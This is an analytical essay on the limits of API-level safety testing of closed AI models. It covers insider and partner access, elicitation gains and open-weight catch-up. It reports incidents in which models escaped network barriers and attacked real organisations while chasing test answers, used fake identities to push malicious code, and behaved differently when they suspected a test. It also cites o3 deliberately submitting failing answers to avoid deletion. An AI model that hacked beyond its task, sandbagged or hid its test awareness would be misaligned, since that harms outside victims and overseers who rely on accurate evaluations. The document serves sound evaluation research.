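An AI developer's employees can use its models without stealing them, and may face fewer safeguards than customers do. Developers make helpful-only versions for their own testing, and their internal tools may be less restricted than their products. The routes premise of the equal-access argument has to cover these employees, outside organisations that a developer has approved for looser access, and models that cause harm when nobody asked them to.

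### What staff can do

An API-level test of a helpful-only version is a fairly good guide to what an employee could get from that version by prompting, but a worse guide to what they could do by retraining the model or using a newer one that outside testers have never seen.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends protection against misuse by insiders only at its threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Developers should then argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover everyone at the company, including the chief executive, and account for internal tools that are less restricted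 than the products and staff who alter a model without permission.

This recommendation, like the policy's others, is not a promise. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic's recommendations for the two chemical and biological weapons thresholds cover only product use and theft of the weights. This gap is curious because the lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training, which many employees of an AI company have.

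As public safeguards improve, employees account for a larger share of the remaining risk. This weakens one defence of API-level testing, that a company has few employees and knows who they are, while its customers may number in the millions. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million would try to use a model for mass harm. Ten million customers would include about ten such people, and 3,000 employees with access to a helpful-only version would include 0.003 on average. If the public safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of those customers, an average of 0.01 would get through. Employees would then make up almost a quarter of the remaining total, which tests of the public interface would miss.

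OpenAI also discusses malicious insiders mainly in relation to its most dangerous models. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires protections at the "Critical" threshold to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. At the "High" threshold, it requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, although security controls at that level may also limit staff access. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

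### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's November 2026 model has two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it. This arrangement makes sense because a security team looking for flaws in its own software needs much the same help as a criminal looking for them, so a filter that stops the criminal will often stop the team too.

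OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI (2026) encouraged security teams to apply and admitted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

A test of Fable can't establish how much risk Mythos poses. Suppose the model underlying both can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and Fable's safeguards let through 2 per cent of requests while Mythos's let through 90 per cent. Testers would record a success rate of about 1 per cent for Fable and 45 per cent for Mythos.

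Testers can learn more about Fable by testing Mythos than the reverse. If both versions have the same tools, the most that testers can get from Mythos is an upper limit for Fable, though that limit may be far too high, as with a helpful-only version.

Defenders of tiered access reply that approved partners are much less likely to misuse the model, an argument OpenAI's framework calls "Trust-based Access". The argument can be sound even if the model is very capable. On the earlier invented figures, 50,000 people at partner organisations would include, on average, 0.05 who want to cause mass harm. If vetting kept out nine in ten, 0.005 would remain, which is half the number expected to get past the public safeguards. So the partners might add less risk than the public does, despite having a more dangerous tool.

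The risk from approved partners depends on how well the developer vets them, which testers can't measure by querying the model. Vetting has to cover partners' security as well as their intentions. If each of 500 partners independently had a 1 per cent chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so that year would be over 99 per cent. The developer might close the account within hours, but until then an outsider would have a kind of access that the public testers never examined.

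An evaluator can address this by testing each version that a developer offers and naming it in the report. This takes little extra work when the versions differ only in their filters. A harder problem is that the model may do something harmful while carrying out a legitimate task for an honest partner.

### Break-ins without an attacker

OpenAI's framework treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as separate sources of harm, with separate safeguards. A misaligned model pursues aims or uses methods its developer did not intend. To argue that such a model won't cause severe harm, OpenAI may try to show that it can't carry out the harmful task alone, that it reliably respects human values and instructions, that oversight would stop it in time, or that it has no way to act on the outside world.

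In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while the company was testing how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters used in its products to measure their maximum ability. It was also not running the monitors that read the models' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet, but they got around the barrier.

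The models were looking for answers to the test. They reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No customer was involved, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the models already had the answers they needed, but misinterpreted the scoring as requiring more.

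OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also calculated that its latest reasoning monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore poor evidence about what would happen to someone using ChatGPT, but much better evidence that a closed model can do harm other than through its customers.

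Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. All took place in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built, with the released products' safeguards switched off. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
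| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that the internet was a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also found that Claude Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so, as with OpenAI, a customer would have been better protected than the victims of the tests were.

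Anthropic's pre-release audits had not led it to expect misconduct this serious, even though it had full access to its models. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which the company found in August after gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. A small outside team could hardly search that many.

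### What a capability test leaves out

In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do when asked for its best performance, from propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do. O'Brien argues that propensity matters more as models become able to do dangerous things.

The equal-access argument concerns capability. Its inequality compares the performance two groups of people can get from a model, but in these incidents no one was trying to get anything harmful. A tester could have measured Mythos 5's hacking ability perfectly without learning that it would attack strangers while working on a training exercise.

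Capability tests help when a model is weak. A model that can't break into a well-defended network won't do so by accident, whatever its tendencies. Anthropic's policy allows developers to rely heavily on such limits while the risk of serious sabotage by a model is only plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy also calls for evidence about the model's tendencies, monitoring, and restrictions on what the model can reach. After July 2026, the leading developers could no longer argue that their models were too weak to hack a real company.

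Testers can test propensity through an API. They can give the model a long task, a set of tools and a tempting way to cheat, then watch what it does. But the test has to resemble the conditions in which the model will work, which vary widely. Anthropic said it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that contained mixed signals about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. The runs that led to its incidents also lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, far longer than a question-and-answer exchange.

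The tester also needs access to the right model. Outsiders who tested only OpenAI's public products before July would never have encountered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better if it thinks somebody is testing it, much as a driver slows down near a police car. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

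A model that suspects a test in ordinary use might behave the same way there as in an evaluation, so the figure does not mean that 96 per cent of the results were wrong. The results mislead when the model suspects a test more often in one setting than in the other. Suppose a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluations, testers will see misbehaviour in about 2.7 per cent of them. If it suspects a test in only 30 per cent of real tasks, the true rate in use will be about 14.6 per cent.

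Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72 per cent and mentioned it in 11 per cent. A tester who counted only these mentions would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

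Capability scores can also understate what a model can do. In another case O'Brien describes, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that included a note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score.

A model might also behave worse in tests than in real use, because it could do things to apparently fictional victims that it would avoid doing to real ones. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and continued the attack. Anthropic tested whether the apparent simulation made a difference by replaying parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often, but attacked about as much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

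*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in simulated versions of a UK AISI test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. I would be more reluctant to rely on good behaviour in a test, since a model that suspects it is being tested may have a reason to behave well.

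### Apollo Research's case for looking inside

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that outside testers can no longer trust black-box results about deception and loss of control. Its main experimental evidence comes from work with OpenAI on o3. When researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, o3's rate of covert misconduct rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such reasoning. An ordinary API user can't edit a model's reasoning like this.

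A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which used tools for reading the model's internal signals. The study found unspoken awareness of a test at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model put into words. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals linked to this awareness in two models, some kinds of misconduct increased.

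Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's activations. It also wants them to be able to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, where the developer can do so. More generally, it argues that outside testers should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it.

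The o3 experiment supports only part of this list. It required control over the model's reasoning, which a developer could provide without revealing any activations. The evidence from Mythos Preview is a better argument for white-box access, because reading the model's text would not have revealed the unspoken cases.

Apollo Research also advises testers to assume that awareness of a test always has a material effect on black-box results. That is prudent, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt to tell the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It suggests that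 testers can learn something about the problem from prompts alone, although they can't tell how many models already suspected a test before reading the extra line.

Better access to the internals doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's white-box analysis of Mythos 5.2, which found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the test results for the model's awareness.

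### What testers have found by queries

UK AISI found serious misconduct by AI models without examining the models' internals. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

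Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

UK AISI has caught other misconduct in this way. During another cyber test, which a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testers' own systems. In a separate UK AISI study of sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued a sabotage attempt 7 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI warned that the models' awareness of being tested might have affected these results.

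These findings are strong evidence that queries can reveal something about how a model behaves. Anthropic had audited Mythos 5 with full access to its internals and failed to predict what it would do. Long tasks, realistic environments and the absence of filters seem to have mattered more in July than access to activations would have.

Finding the misconduct also took some luck. UK AISI had no monitor watching the runs for it, and discovered it because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. The number of runs mattered too. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate of misconduct were one run in 35, a team that made only 20 runs would see none about 56 per cent of the time.

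The test also put outsiders at risk, which makes it hard to repeat. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and Anthropic has set conditions for partners who run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards. Both changes are sensible, but a model cut off from the internet may be more likely to detect that it is being tested, so safer tests could provide less evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

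Investigating an incident afterwards can require more access than finding it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to work on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

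Newer Claude models have behaved better in simulated versions of these incidents. In Anthropic's replication of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they notice tests more often. Attacks would fall in either case, so counting them can't show which explanation is right. A tester who could suppress the models' awareness of the test could rerun it to find out.

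## What changes after the test: better techniques and published weights

An outside team's result describes what the team could get from a closed model in a particular week or month, but customers may keep using that model for more than a year. The time premise of the equal-access argument is that the result still holds at the end of that time. By then, users may have learned to get more out of the model, even if its developer never retrained it. The developer may also have published the weights, or another company may have released an open-weight model that can do the same things.

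### Getting more from the same model

A prompt can include a few solved examples, or tell the model to work step by step. Tools such as a web browser supply facts the model lacks. Agent software can split a long job into smaller ones, keep a record of failed attempts and have the model try again. A program can collect a hundred answers and submit the best one.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such techniques, along with cheap fine-tuning, on a single scale called "compute-equivalent gain". A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training the model with 5 times the computing power would. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. The table gives some of the estimates, with the access that each technique requires.

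| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use | Open to an API customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times higher | Yes |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times higher | Yes |
| Agents that divide up tasks and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times higher | Yes |
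| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times higher | Yes, with a second model to rate the answers |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | No higher | Only through a fine-tuning endpoint |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from other papers, so each estimate is rough. The models were also much less polished than today's. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a tester gets much of the benefit of these techniques without extra work.

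Early results suggested that better techniques would add less to a model that was already well trained. OpenAI's training had raised GPT-4's success rate on a varied set of agent tasks from 5 to 30 per cent. When outside researchers then improved the prompts, tools and agent software, the rate rose only to 38 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. It also levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, so a larger token budget did not help much. Later models were much better at using a large budget, which makes the time premise less safe than these early results suggested.

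### Larger budgets for each task

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. A model that reaches the limit fails, even if it was making progress. With more tokens, it can explore further, run more commands and recover from mistakes. When the record of its work grows too long for it to read at once, the agent software replaces the older part with a summary.

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that UK AISI and the security company Irregular had each tried much higher token limits on their private cyber tasks. Until about November 2025, extra tokens had rarely changed results, but newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number. Models solved about 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about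 the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeded 10 per cent of the time with 2.5 million tokens and gained four points with each doubling, it would reach about 27 per cent with 50 million.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

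UK AISI had acknowledged in May that its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple agent software understated what models could do. These constraints let it measure horizons and compare them across models, which is reasonable for tracking progress. But anyone who treated the lower figures as a ceiling would have underestimated what the same weights could do by a factor of six or seven.

Someone with little skill can get better results from a model by paying for more tokens. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical ability from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview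 completed both simulated attacks.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) looked beyond cybersecurity, testing six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with 5 million to 30 million tokens per task, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. The models could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits on tests of computer use, advanced mathematics and expert knowledge, and newer models generally gained more at large budgets. The methods were deliberately simple, so someone who adapted the software to a particular task could probably do better.

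On HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations, however, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model can't check a laboratory protocol that way, so a hacking test result probably goes out of date faster than one about biological weapons.

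Even in cybersecurity, the gains vary. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs would have scored if they had stopped at lower budgets. Larger budgets helped on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but very unevenly. They brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive exercise.

Some of these gains point to a weakness in the effort premise as much as the time premise, since testers could have used the larger budget on the first day. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so running 71 tasks five times each would cost only about $3,550. Speed is a harder constraint than money. If every run used its full allowance, a team would have to process 17.75 billion tokens, or about 41,000 a second, to finish in five days. A team sharing a rate-limited endpoint can't do that, but a customer can spread the same work over a year.

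### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because agent software and other techniques keep improving. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 repeats this. OpenAI therefore accepts that the time premise may be false, since the same access and effort could get more from a model later than on the day of the test.

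If a test result is only a lower bound on a model's capability, a score below a danger threshold doesn't show that the model's real capability is below it too. Yet under OpenAI's 2025 framework, when a model's automated test scores stay under preset levels, the company may conclude that the model has not reached a capability threshold and take no further action. This is consistent with treating scores as lower bounds only if the preset levels are far enough below the dangerous level to allow for later gains from better techniques.

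Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" for this purpose, so that a developer adds protections before a model reaches a known hazardous level. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also mentions "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't specify their size. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 14-hour attacks, and tests it with 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI's figures suggest that, for the strongest models, the developer might have to treat a measured horizon of about two hours as a warning. That margin would cover larger token budgets but not new techniques.

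A margin this wide would also catch models that will never become dangerous. There is a reasonable argument for a narrower margin when testers have already used a large budget. Developers now use so much reinforcement learning that models probably show most of what they can do on the kinds of task used in training. The argument is weaker for messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and a real attack may be one.

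Developers could also try to create the stronger version themselves. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, recommends that companies train versions specialised in dangerous tasks and test those. It found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that there was limited evidence the company was doing it. OpenAI has since trained such versions of gpt-oss, but gpt-oss is an open-weight model. One reader of the post pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist when the model is released, partly because other people will later build better agent software for it. Developers can test something closer to that version, but they can't know in advance what other people will build.

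### Retesting and withdrawal

The best defence of API-level testing is that the developer of a closed model can respond to new techniques. According to Zhang, the developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. None of these measures works once people have downloaded the weights.

Casper and colleagues contrast two cases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

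If a developer can respond in this way, a test result only has to hold until the next test, or until the developer retires the model, as OpenAI is about to do with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. If a developer retested its model every month, a new technique that appeared at a random moment would go untested for about two weeks on average. With a test every six months, the average would be three months.

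How much harm the delay allows depends on the kind of harm. GPT-4o's flattery did its damage gradually, over many conversations, so withdrawing the update prevented most of what would have followed. Withdrawal would help less in OpenAI's most serious categories, because one of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. For example, an attacker who had already obtained a working protocol would still have it after the developer withdrew the model.

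The developer may also not retest the model. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether an update is needed. It won't consider one needed if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

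The exception for unchanged capabilities could be a problem because, if outsiders find a better way to use the same weights, OpenAI may need a new test to discover that the model's capabilities have changed. The company says it follows progress in elicitation, and it may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has changed. But these measures depend on someone at OpenAI connecting a new technique with an old model, when most of its evaluators are probably working on the next release. Waiting for that release doesn't help if customers can still use the old model.

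Outside testers are in a weaker position because those who had a helpful-only version before launch may have lost access to it afterwards. They could then repeat their tests only on the public product, and the results would not be comparable with the earlier ones.

None of this helps with a stolen copy, because the thief can try every new technique on it. For theft, the time premise therefore has to hold without the developer's help, and OpenAI's lower-bound statement is a good reason to think it won't.

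### When a developer publishes the weights later

A developer can also give up its ability to respond by publishing a model's weights. xAI launched Grok-1 as a closed chatbot in November 2023 and published the weights in March 2024. It released the raw model from before any training for conversation, so people who downloaded it had no trained refusals to remove. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which it had used in its products the year before. The download page included instructions for running the model but no safety test results.

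Publishing Grok 2.5's weights probably added little danger, because people could already download stronger models, including gpt-oss. Developers have a commercial reason to wait until a model is out of date before publishing its weights, and by then it may add little to what is freely available. Later publication is therefore less worrying than theft while the model is still current.

Some developers, however, publish a model's weights only a few weeks after launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights at the end of the month. Anyone who tested K3 in those two weeks was testing a closed model that would soon have open weights. UK AISI planned to wait for the weights before running its own cyber tests.

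Developers can study misuse before they publish a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In February 2019, the company held back the largest version over concerns about misuse. It published those weights in November with a report on the risks, which included work by outside researchers on fine-tuning the model to write extremist propaganda. GPT-2 was far weaker than any current model, but this order of events was sensible because the researchers studied a kind of misuse that publication would make possible.

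Once a model's weights are published, scores from tests through the public interface lose nearly all their value, because the filters, monitoring and bans no longer apply. Scores from a helpful-only version are still useful as a lower bound on what anyone can now get from the model. Under OpenAI's policy, publishing the weights can require new tests, and those should include fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights. This can reveal a good deal about how people use a model, but it won't show what they could do after fine-tuning it. If a developer might publish the weights, evaluators should test what fine-tuning makes possible while the developer can still decide not to.

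### How far behind open-weight models are

Even if a developer protects its weights and never publishes them, other companies may publish the weights of models with similar abilities. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, collects the group's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured this lag on hacking tasks.

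| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall capability since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | An index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI found that the gap in cyber, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The best current estimate is about half a year. Distillation is one likely cause of the narrowing.

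The lag also depends on which tests researchers choose. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be a better estimate of the lag on new tasks.

In UK AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models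 will match the large jump in cyber capability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

Safeguards hardly affected these tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and UK AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

### The falling cost of a given ability

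An ability can also spread because it becomes cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), estimates the fall at about 47 per cent a quarter across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At the 13-fold annual rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

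Prices fell much faster in one of the article's examples. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, of 5 to 10 times a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from about 3 to 1,000 times. At five times a year, the $10,000 task would still cost $400 after two years.

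These figures track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a given score. That is usually a newer model than the one an outside team tested, so the tested model won't necessarily become 13 times cheaper to use. The newer model may also be closed, with its own safeguards, as in the OpenAI example. A lower price helps an attacker most when the model is also open-weight.

That combination already exists. UK AISI found that V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. When someone runs a model at home, no provider monitors their requests.

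### What the catch-up means for a closed model's test

A closed model's test results can serve as a forecast. If the model can break into a certain kind of network today, people will probably be able to download one that can do the same in about six months. UK AISI describes this lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards.

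A test of the public interface is a poor basis for this forecast, because people who download a comparable model in six months will be able to remove its safeguards. A result from a helpful-only version is much closer to the capabilities they will have. It may still be too low, since they can also fine-tune the model and use as many tokens as they can afford.

The forecast can matter a great deal to defenders. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can run. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, so the practical response is to deliver such fixes to users faster.

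Defenders of API-level testing can draw a different conclusion from the same lag. If attackers can download an equally capable model, they gain little by breaking into a closed one, so theft and later publication add danger only while the closed model is ahead. With a six-month lag, a thief who takes the weights one month after release has about five months' lead over everyone else, and one who takes them in the seventh month has none. On this view, the routes and time premises have to hold for about half a year.

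Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These limits are sensible because, without them, each company could justify weakening its safeguards by pointing to its least careful competitor.

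The extra risk from theft shrinks as a closed model ages, but outside teams usually test the newest closed models before release. Theft would add the most risk then, because those models are still ahead of models with published weights. A six-month lead is also long enough for an attack that would be impossible without the stolen model.

A developer would also need evidence that an open-weight model had caught up on the dangerous task itself, which an average score can't provide. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps, then stalled.

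## What an API-level result can support

When a test of a closed model finds nothing dangerous, readers may conclude that customers can't get dangerous help from the model, that the model lacks the ability to give such help, or that it is safe in general. These claims need different tests, and good evidence for one can barely support another.

### Four claims and the tests they need

| Claim | Test it needs | What it assumes | What ends its validity |
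|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers cannot get this help | Persistent attempts through the public interface, with every tool and fine-tuning service that customers have | Testers get at least as much from the model as customers will, and the safeguards stay as strong | A new jailbreak, tool or fine-tuning service |
| The model lacks this ability | A helpful-only version with filters off, a large token budget, and fine-tuning on correct examples | The testers' methods come close to the best available, and the model hides nothing from all of them | Further training, or a much better technique |
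| Theft would not be catastrophic | Fine-tuning with a thief's likely budget and data, and a comparison with open-weight models | The thief has no better data, skills or later techniques than the testers allowed for | A better technique, which the developer can't keep from a stolen copy |
| The model will not act harmfully by itself | Long, realistic tasks with tools and chances to cheat, on every version in use, including internal ones | The model behaves the same way when it suspects a test | A new version, wider permissions, or an incident |

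API-level testing can supply most of the evidence for the first claim if testers get everything customers get. It can also supply much of the evidence for the fourth, since UK AISI found serious misconduct through queries alone. For the second and third claims, queries without fine-tuning give only a lower bound on what the model could do.

The second claim is the most useful one about misuse. If a model can't do a dangerous task even after well-funded fine-tuning, neither customers nor a thief with similar resources can get it to do the task. But if customers can't get a model to do the task through the API, a thief who has the weights may still be able to. A developer that can support only the first claim therefore still has to show that nobody will steal the weights, or that a thief would gain little from them.

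If testers get working attack code through the public interface, they have disproved the first two claims for that kind of attack, and a thief could get the same code from a stolen copy of the model.

A team with an API key and one week therefore has evidence only for a weak form of the first claim, limited to the version it tested and the help it asked the model for. But a summary such as "external testing found no dangerous capabilities" sounds like the second claim.

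### Adding up the routes

To compare the routes by which a model could cause harm, an evaluator can multiply the chance of harm by each route by the size of that harm, then add the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃

In this table, p is the chance that someone causes serious harm by a given route while the model is in use, and h is the average harm if that happens, in arbitrary units. All the numbers are invented.

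| Route | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Expected harm if theft is ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | 4% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
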